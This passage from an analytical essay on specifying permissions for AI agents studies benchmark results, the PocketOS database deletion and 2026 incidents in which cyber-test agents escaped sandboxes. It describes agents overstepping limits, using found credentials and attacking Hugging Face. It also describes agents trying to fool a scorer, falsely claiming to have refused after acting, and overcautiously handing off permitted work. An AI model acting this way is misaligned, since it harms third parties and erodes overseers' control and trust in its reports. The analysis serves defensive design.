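That figure sounds worse than it is because by far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which Claude did 449 times. The prompt forbids this, but a customer would hardly notice. Claude also skipped the required calculator 11 times and did the arithmetic itself. The most serious violations, which matter more to someone writing permissions, were rarer. In seven cases, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. Neither of the other models made this error.

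Some of the violations may not be violations of the airline's policy. In one run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others, and the agent did so correctly. AgentPex marked it down for not looking up the reservations again afterwards, but that step came from the plan the model predicted.

Limited evidence suggests that the extraction is reliable. For the telecom version, people checked 13 reported violations of output rules and found no false alarms. Nine of ten sampled rules matched the prompt fully, and the tenth had lost a condition. Nine of ten sampled passages from the prompt appeared among the rules. However, if a fifth of all reported violations were false, a sample of 13 would still contain no false alarms about 5% of the time. Nobody reports the same check for the airline rules, and one published example looks wrong. It forbids a cancellation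 directly after a compensation certificate, on the grounds that a refund must follow verification.

### Recognising when not to act

Some requests should make an agent stop even when no written rule forbids the next call. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do so, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task but refuse or ask on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter.

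They distinguish eight scenarios. The agent can recognise five of them before it calls any tool: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes and insufficient tools. It discovers the other three while it carries out the task: a tool failure, conflicting evidence and an emerging risk.

An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero. If an agent acts with probability $p$ regardless of the task, it passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

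Among 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. On average, models handled 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act but only 59.1% of those in which they should not. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping. Models refused about equally often whether the task would change something or only produce a report.

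Of the two leading models, the one that was better at abstaining was worse at acting. Opus 4.7 abstained correctly in 79.0% of cases and acted correctly in 76.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained correctly in 65.4% and acted correctly in 90.5%. Which is preferable depends on the losses from each kind of error. An airline might accept more unnecessary questions before cancellations than before seat enquiries, and a single combined score would hide that choice.

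In one task with contradictory instructions for rebooking, seven models cancelled the customer's flight before they pointed out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs in which agents should have abstained, they acted and then claimed to have refused. An operator who read only the final message would wrongly believe that the agent had not acted. When the trigger appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had shown the trigger to the model, so more information in the context would not have prevented most of them.

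An automated pipeline produced the environments and tasks, and each model attempted each task once. Three people rated between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed, so flawed tasks can't explain much of a 40% failure rate.

### The same policy in the prompt and at an enforcement point

Reddy and colleagues compared two versions of the airline agent, both with the policy in the prompt. In one version, an enforcement point also applied four checks, which read the database and blocked forbidden calls. The checks covered cancellation eligibility, baggage, the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

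With gpt-4o-mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test. Blocking calls can increase success here because an agent can still do the right thing after a blocked call but can't undo a wrong cancellation later in the conversation.

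The difference was largest when a customer gave false information to get a cancellation. Across several models and settings, agents with the checks solved this task in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them solved it in at most one of 16. A better prompt would probably not help, because the model already had the rule but relied on the customer's account of the facts. The enforcement point instead checked those facts in the database.

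Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt could replace the checks in other cases. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites results that partly answer this question, from software that sits between an agent and its tools. With only a general instruction in the prompt, agents made unauthorised calls in 48.5% to 68.5% of cases. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced this to between 4.0% and 37.0%, which is still too wide a range to plan around. When the software hid the forbidden tools from the model, the rate was zero.

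A prompt is also limited by the information available to the model. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that adding the organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, but the model still lacked the facts it needed to apply them. An enforcement point with access to those facts could apply the rules without relying on the model to guess.

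*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes a comparison by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. They tested an unprotected agent, an agent with rules only in its prompt, and an agent with a checkpoint before each tool call on 144 scenarios in simulated settings such as human resources. The checkpoint pauses a call if a required field is missing, the agent cannot confirm the current state, or nobody has authorised the action. It then asks the user, runs one limited check or hands over to a person.

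The checkpoint, which was ordinary software, blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, so roughly one in ten still got through. Usability in scenarios where the agent had permission was 75% to 92%, so the checkpoint also held up some legitimate work. Ge and colleagues note that the researchers supplied the conditions themselves. The experiment therefore tests how well a checkpoint enforces requirements, not whether those requirements were right.

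Once an enforcement point has blocked a call, the agent has to find another way to complete the task. Models usually accept the refusal. In *AgentLTL* (2026), they repeated a blocked call after a warning in 0.16% to 4.08% of cases, depending on the type of rule. But an agent that accepts a refusal can still fail the task. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept running into the same check and failed all five attempts.

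### Contracts, plans and runtime rules

Soteria is designed to prevent such dead ends by checking a plan before the agent makes any call. It uses two kinds of specification, tool contracts and policy specifications. A tool contract specifies what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. For a payment, the amount must be positive and the payment method must be valid, and the tool returns a confirmation number. A policy specification, like the two formulas above, covers the whole sequence of calls. It can also require that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup, which requires some of the same tracking as information-flow rules.

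Enforcement then works like this:

1. The model writes a plan as a small program with branches, for example to cancel if the booking is less than a day old and otherwise to decline.
2. A theorem prover checks that every path satisfies the contracts and policy specifications and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the check fails, the model gets the reason and revises the plan.
3. The agent carries out the task with the remaining steps in view. It may deviate from the plan, but the monitor checks every call.
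4. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find a permitted alternative.
5. If a tool's result breaks its contract, the run stops, because the proof relied on that contract.

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has no such plan. Each of its rules specifies an action that triggers a check and a condition that must hold, and its monitor blocks calls that fail the check. The Soteria paper translates its specifications into AgentSpec's format and compares the two systems on the 50 airline tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, then the total number of violations.

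| Model | Policy in the prompt only | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% (29) | 50% (8) | 60% (0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% (25) | 36% (14) | 62% (0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% (28) | 26% (21) | 70% (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% (11) | 56% (7) | 88% (0) |

The column of zeros shows little beyond the fact that the monitor works, because Soteria counts violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The success rates are more informative, but they also depend on the formulas, because a completed task with a violation counts as a failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, adding the monitor to an agent that already had verified plans left the completion rate at 62% but raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 38% to 62%.

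Soteria's lead over AgentSpec also varies. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also costs more, at about 80 cents per airline task with Opus 4.6, compared with 34 cents for AgentSpec.

Plans helped most where agents were too cautious. In the retail version, Opus 4.6 without guardrails often gathered everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With Soteria, it did so in all of them, and its success rate rose from 46.5% to 90.4%, a gain that blocking calls alone could not have achieved.

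### Violations that pass every check

Like the calendar's rule about notices, some of Soteria's formulas don't quite match the sentences they come from. For example, the compensation policy grants $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in either case. Two passengers on a delayed flight should get $100 in total, but the monitor would also let the agent send $200, and the run would count as free of violations.

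Translation errors also account for most of the violations that another system missed. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, which reduced violations 26-fold on the airline tasks and 4.5-fold on the retail tasks. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 involved two clauses that the compiled rules left out, and five involved a missing requirement to look up the order first. The other 14 involved the customer's confirmation, which the compiled rules required, but not for the tool that changes a customer's address.

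Rules can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues had a model compile an airline policy into rules that, after an audit, blocked no correct solution. When they compiled the same document again, the new rules wrongly blocked 14 of 55 cases in one test and 10 of 49 in another. Reddy and colleagues found that 40 of the 42 calls stopped by their baggage check were part of the reference solution. Their cancellation check stopped 161 calls, none of them wrongly. Their check that agents read before writing wrongly stopped 20 of 90 calls. In those cases, the agent had skipped the required read but was about to make the right change. Agents did slightly better without this check.

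For some rules, a better translation would not be enough. A sample plan in *Soteria* lets an insured customer cancel only for health or weather reasons, but the corresponding formula checks only whether the customer is insured. Someone could add the reason to the formula, but the enforcement point would then be checking a word the model entered based on what the customer said. Verifying that the customer is ill would require a doctor's note and a person to read it.

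Sometimes the policy's meaning is unclear. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, which is possible because business tickets can be cancelled. *Soteria* treats this as a workaround that the policy does not permit. But the run received full marks on the benchmark, which compares final databases, so the benchmark's own solution probably includes the upgrade. The 24 formulas would not resolve this disagreement, because an agent would satisfy all of them if it upgraded the ticket, looked it up again, confirmed that no segment had been flown and then cancelled.

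A call can comply with every rule and still not do what the customer asked. Sophia had two flights on 22 May and asked the agent to cancel the one with the code HSR97W. If both were eligible for cancellation and the agent had cancelled the other one, the call would still have satisfied every formula about lookups, flown segments and insurance. The enforcement point could require that the code in the call also appear in the customer's last message. That would work for Sophia, but if a customer wrote "cancel the later one", the agent would have to repeat the flight's date and destination and wait for the customer to confirm.

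### When a requirement can go to the model

If software cannot check a requirement, an analyst has to assign it to the model or to a person. The analyst must decide how much evidence to require before choosing the model.

A test without violations only puts an upper limit on the likely violation rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the test runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So 250 clean runs are still compatible with a rate of 1.2%, or 120 wrong cancellations among 10,000 requests. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs, counting only those in which the model has an opportunity to break the rule. Running 50 tasks five times each gives less evidence than running 250 different tasks.

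The test also has to resemble the job. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the older model Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that violated the policy, but with access to tools it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. Asking it questions about the policy would not have revealed this behavior.

Short tests that present one refund at a time would also miss the effect of earlier actions. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 small models on queues of ten items, such as refunds, in which the seventh was forbidden. Correctly acting on a similar but permitted item earlier in the queue made models more likely to act on the forbidden one. A test in which every customer tells the truth would not show whether an agent resists a false claim, which agents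 without checks rarely did in Reddy and colleagues' task. Each of these results describes one model with one prompt, so a new version of either needs a new test.

How much of this is worth doing depends on the harm a breach would do. The airline could leave the ban on subjective comments to the model after a modest test, because a breach does little damage and is visible in the transcript. It could also let the model work out which booking a customer means, provided the customer confirms the details before anything irreversible happens. The airline has more reason to check eligibility for cancellation in code. With only the policy in its prompt, Opus 4.6 violated at least one specification in 18% of the airline tasks. Newer models may do better, but most of the eligibility rule depends on facts in the database, and a few lines of code can check those every time.

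## A coding agent that deleted a production database

The airline's checks work because its agent can cancel a booking only through a tool that the airline built. A coding agent usually also has a command line, from which it can reach any service whose password it finds. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, such an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. PocketOS and its hosting provider both published accounts, and comparing them helps separate fact from claim.

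### What happened at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, posted his account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running the language model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before these reach production, the live system. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the data. The deletion took four steps:

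1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It looked for another and found an API token, a string of characters that authenticates requests to a service, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of the storage volume that held the production database.
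4. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the request, the token and the immediate deletion, but describes the tokens and backups differently.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource | Narrower tokens existed, down to a single environment, but the setup page did not make the choice obvious |
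| Backups | They were in the same volume and went with it; the newest usable copy was three months old | Offsite copies survived, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |

Both could be partly right about the tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace, a project or an environment, and mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps. A token created to manage domains in production might therefore have been able to delete the production volume.

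Crane restored the old copy. On Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers at their counters, while he reconstructed bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces his post announcing that the data had been recovered, dated 27 April. Crane and Railway's chief executive agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane's customers had by then been without their data for more than 30 hours.

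It is less clear which instructions the agent broke. Crane's project rules told it never to guess. The other rule he reproduces, from the agent's own reply to him, forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is software for tracking versions of code, so read literally, that rule did not cover a request to a hosting company. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane showed his rules file, describes a general ban on unrequested destructive commands. (ServiceNow sells software for governing agents.)

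When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) and many other reports described this answer as an apology or a confession. The answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation of a past action from the conversation alone. The log of tool calls is better evidence of what the agent did, but it doesn't establish why either.

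### A goal tree for preserved data

The rental firms could live with a short outage but not with lost bookings. For every record $r$, the goal "production data is preserved" could therefore be

$$\mathit{Entered}(r) \land \neg \mathit{Retired}(r) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le h}\,[\mathit{Readable}(r) \lor \mathit{Retired}(r)]$$

A record is retired when somebody with the authority to do so has decided to delete it. Until then, any interruption must end within $h$ hours. For deletions by an agent, the goal has two subgoals:

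- **No production data disappears without approval.**
  - The agent does not request the deletion.
  - The agent has no credential that permits it.
  - Railway's software does not carry out the request until a person has approved it.
- **Data that disappears anyway is back within $h$ hours.**
  - A recent copy exists.
  - Deleting the original leaves the copy intact.
  - Somebody can find the copy and put it into service in time.

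The first subgoal is met if any one of its three conditions holds, because a deletion needs all of the following: a request, a valid credential and a server that carries it out. The second subgoal needs all three of its conditions, and it can't replace the first because bookings entered since the last copy would still be missing.

On 24 April, all three conditions for the first subgoal were false. For the second subgoal, a copy had survived if Railway's account is right, but Crane didn't know about it and spent Saturday working from payment records.

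### What was foreseeable

Agents had destroyed live data before. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database and then said a rollback would not work, although the customer recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. In February 2026, a Claude Code agent destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, after what Fortune (2026) describes as a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

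An obstacle counts as foreseeable in the table below if there was evidence of it before 24 April.

| Obstacle | Evidence before the event | Foreseeable by |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks for other credentials when its own fails | Anthropic had described overeager behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, Cursor and users who read the card |
| An agent doing test or cleanup work destroys live data | The Replit and DataTalks.Club incidents | Anyone who followed them |
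| A token for domains can also delete volumes | Users had asked for narrower tokens for years, according to Crane | Railway, and Crane if he had tested the token |
| The API deletes a volume at once | Railway's dashboard already delayed the same action by 48 hours | Railway |
| Backups disappear with the original | Railway's documentation said so, according to Crane | Crane |
| A copy survives, but the customer does not know | None in either account | Railway, perhaps |

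The first row relies on Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which refers to that system card, the model's safety report. The article's own examples include an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

This table makes the deletion look easier to predict than it was. It lists only obstacles that occurred, whereas an analyst in March would have had to pick them out of a much longer list that also included ransomware, faulty disks and an unpaid hosting bill. The evidence was also spread across several companies. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and the page where he created it had no warning about this.

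### Which resolutions depend on the model

Most of the possible resolutions are forms of prevention or restoration, but they rely on very different things.

| Resolution | What it relies on | If the model ignores its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to delete | The model following it | Fails |
| A narrower credential | A suitable token type, and no broader token within reach | Works |
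| Separate test and production systems | No shared credentials or storage | Works |
| Confirmation by a person | A prompt that the agent cannot answer or avoid, and an attentive person | Works only if software outside the model asks, and the person notices the danger |
| A backup the agent cannot reach | Separate access rights, frequent copies and a tested way to restore them | Works, except for data newer than the copy |

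Improving the model does not remove the need for the other four. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data.

A narrower credential applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task needs. The staging task needed no access to production. But issuing the agent a narrow token would not have helped at PocketOS while a broad one was still in a file it could read. The permission specification has to account for everything the agent can reach, including credentials nobody meant to give it.

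Separation fails in a similar way. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked in production. At DataTalks.Club, the engineer Alexey Grigorev had added a new website to the setup that managed the course platform, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he writes that the agent had advised him to keep the two apart.

An agent with a command line may be able to complete a confirmation step itself. If Railway's API had required the caller to type the volume's name, the agent could have typed it. Crane therefore wants approval to come through another channel, such as a text message. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in two places, but he notes that somebody can still remove both protections from the command line. An agent with his access rights could also remove them.

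Backups need the same independence. Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared with his database, and he recovered his data, including one table of 1,943,200 rows, only because Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see. He now keeps copies outside the tool that manages the rest of his infrastructure. Every night, software also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This checks that a recent backup exists and can be restored, but not that it would survive the deletion of the original database, so he still needs the separate copies.

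Since the incident, Railway delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made in the dashboard. It also delays the deletion of backups. This protects even customers who have never thought about agents, as long as no other request can skip the delay.

### Permissions and failure conditions for PocketOS

A specification based on this analysis might look as follows. The time limits are illustrative.

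Permissions:

1. In staging, the agent may read, change and delete anything, using a credential that works only there.
2. The agent may read only the files in its workspace. Credentials for other purposes are kept elsewhere.
3. The agent may read production logs. It may not write to production or delete anything there.
4. The agent may not change backups, deletion protection or its own access rights.
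5. Only a person may order the deletion of a production volume. The order goes through an account that the agent cannot use, and takes effect after 48 hours.

Failure conditions:

1. A production record that nobody has retired is unreadable for more than four hours.
2. The newest copy that somebody has successfully restored in a test is more than a day old.
3. A credential that can delete production data is readable from the agent's workspace.
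4. The agent attempts to change production, even if an enforcement point blocks the attempt.

Software outside the model can enforce all five permissions. The operating system can restrict access to files, and Railway can restrict tokens and delay deletions. A sixth rule would be worth including, that the agent should stop and report a credential that doesn't work. The model itself would have to follow this rule, so the data should survive even if the model breaks it.

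The second and third failure conditions describe hazards, so they can be true before anybody loses data. The third had been true at PocketOS since the day somebody saved the token in that file, and a credential scanner might have found the token. The second was also true, because Crane's newest usable copy was three months old. The fourth would reveal an agent that keeps testing its limits, even if every attempt fails.

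### How well people review commands

The standard safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was an approval prompt before each command or file change. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because an attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests. However, people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

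Measuring reviewers' attention requires commands they should reject. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once per session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier (a second language model) decides whether to block a command, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing. The testers caught a smaller share of the classifier's misses than of all commands (13.6%), which suggests that both struggled with the same commands.

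Testers also seemed to become habituated to the prompts, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop might be because hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers also had nothing to lose in a test environment, so a founder looking at a command for his own database might do better. And Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

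Many users never see the permission prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

### How often automated approval fails

The classifier's error rate depends heavily on the commands in the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
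|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real actions by agents that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration scenarios | 81% |

The second figure comes from Anthropic's earlier account. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

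The third comes from an independent stress test summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used deliberately ambiguous scenarios, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. But it also found a gap that matters in ordinary work. Auto mode lets agents edit project files without a classifier check, because developers can review and reverse the edits later. Some of those files control live systems, so an edit can cause damage before anyone reviews it.

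In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. A person could review 40 blocked calls properly, but probably not 10,000 permission prompts. The classifier is therefore useful, though too unreliable to be the only protection for a production database.

It might well have stopped the request at PocketOS, since Anthropic's rules for it treat searching for credentials and unrequested deletion as reasons to block. Nobody has published a test of this, and Cursor is a different product. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Reviewers in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands, but reviewing a single important change is a different task from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

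A person can read an agent's request and still not know the fact that makes it dangerous. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of systems that were already running. He told the agent to remove the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the file from his old computer. The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue, but he had not noticed that the agent had replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.

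A confirmation prompt showing the agent's explanation would have changed nothing, because he had already read that explanation and agreed with it. A useful prompt would have listed what the command was about to delete: one production database, its snapshots, the network and the load balancers. Ordinary software, not the agent, would have produced that list from the live system.

### One person and one deletion

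The sixth assumption was that people and monitors notice errors and correct them in time. An action that takes effect at once and cannot be reversed has to be caught before it runs, when the person must recognise a bad command among many good ones. An average catch rate is also little reassurance to somebody like Crane, who has one production database and may lose it the first time he approves a command too quickly.

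With a delay, a person only has to notice a deletion after it is scheduled, which is easier than recognising it in advance. Crane did not recognise the deletion in advance, but he noticed its effects quickly enough to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. With the 48-hour delay that Railway has since introduced, he could have cancelled the deletion before it destroyed anything. But the service must stop or Railway must send an alert as soon as a deletion is scheduled, because otherwise the 48 hours could pass without anyone noticing.

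This works less well for smaller errors. If the agent had deleted only the bookings for one week in August, PocketOS might not have found out until customers arrived to collect their cars. By then the deletion would be months old, and only a backup made before it would contain the missing bookings.

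## Test agents that reached real systems, and checks on self-set subgoals

The agent at PocketOS came across a powerful credential during routine work. In a cybersecurity test, the developer asks the agent to look for such openings, so the safety of everyone outside the test depends on keeping the agent isolated from their systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that this isolation had failed and that test agents had broken into the systems of companies uninvolved in the tests.

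### What the developers assumed and what happened

The larger incident happened during a test on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer without direct internet access. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses in its products so that it could measure the most the models could do. The safety of the test therefore depended on the assumptions that agents could not reach outside systems and that agents on different tasks could not communicate.

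Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and obtained credentials and some private data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

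There had been earlier signs. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team saw some of the messages later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

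OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic believed this too, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target and broke into a real company's application.

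Both developers stopped the affected tests. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for high-risk work, with two separate layers of network controls. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), software also monitors the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers' environments more strictly.

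### A false assumption and unwritten subgoals

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In requirements terms, an environment assumption was false and the agents pursued subgoals that no analyst had written, two problems that need different remedies.

The safety goal of either test could be that, for every run $r$ and computer system $s$,

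$$\mathit{Accesses}(r, s) \Rightarrow \mathit{InTest}(s)$$

The developers relied on the network to make this true. At Anthropic it was false before any model acted, much like the assumption about wheels at Warsaw. The models also had a wrong process model, in the STPA sense, because the prompt contained the same error. Someone could have found the error by checking the connection before the test, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

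OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but its assumption that the agents had no internet access failed because they kept looking for ways out, including through vulnerabilities that nobody knew about. This complicates Jackson's entailment, which treats $E$ and $S$ as separate premises. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents determined whether $E$ stayed true, whereas the rain at Warsaw did not depend on the braking software. OpenAI needed the much stronger assumption that no sequence of actions open to the agents would give them internet access.

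The unwritten subgoals came from tasks the agents could not complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. For such tasks, the goal "retrieve the flag through this vulnerability" would have failed Letier and van Lamsweerde's realisability test, because circumstances outside the agent's control can make it impossible. OpenAI also describes these tasks as lacking a safe exit. Agents rarely gave up, and turned to subgoals such as finding out how the scorer worked, disguising how they had obtained the flag, and getting into Hugging Face.

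Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, but correct information did not always stop its models. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but never stopped because of it. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year 2026. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against comparing the models on this basis because their tasks differed.

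### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them had a different reason for attacking Hugging Face. These agents had already worked out how to produce the flag. They had also read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so they could fool it.

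The evidence comes from the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A language model judged that 97 of the agents were interested in the scorer or its code, and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and did not have time to check these classifications closely. Most of their analysis of some 1,300 transcripts relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

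If they are right, restricting access to the answers would not have been enough, because the agents mostly had them already. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not examine transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed. Telling them this might have kept them away from Hugging Face, but only because they would have known they could cheat without leaving the test.

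The instructions limited agents to the specified vulnerability, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," so ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack. A few agents declined to take part or held back from particular steps, but most continued the attack. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

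### Obstacles that somebody wants

Obstacle analysis as van Lamsweerde and Letier described it in 2000 treats obstacles as things that happen, such as a lost radio message. In *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (2004), van Lamsweerde added anti-goals, which are obstacles that an attacker wants to bring about. Take the goal that nobody knows information they are not authorised to have:

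$$\neg \mathit{Authorized}(p, i) \Rightarrow \neg \mathit{Knows}(p, i)$$

for every person or component $p$ and item of information $i$. Its negation is an anti-goal:

$$\Diamond\, \exists p, i : \neg \mathit{Authorized}(p, i) \land \mathit{Knows}(p, i)$$

The steps so far are the same as in ordinary obstacle analysis. The analyst then asks who could want this condition, why, and how they could bring it about. Asking why reveals the attacker's larger aims, which go higher in the tree, and asking how reveals the steps, which go lower. Each branch ends in either an anti-requirement, which is a condition the attacker can bring about alone, or a vulnerability, which is a property of the system or its surroundings that the attack needs.

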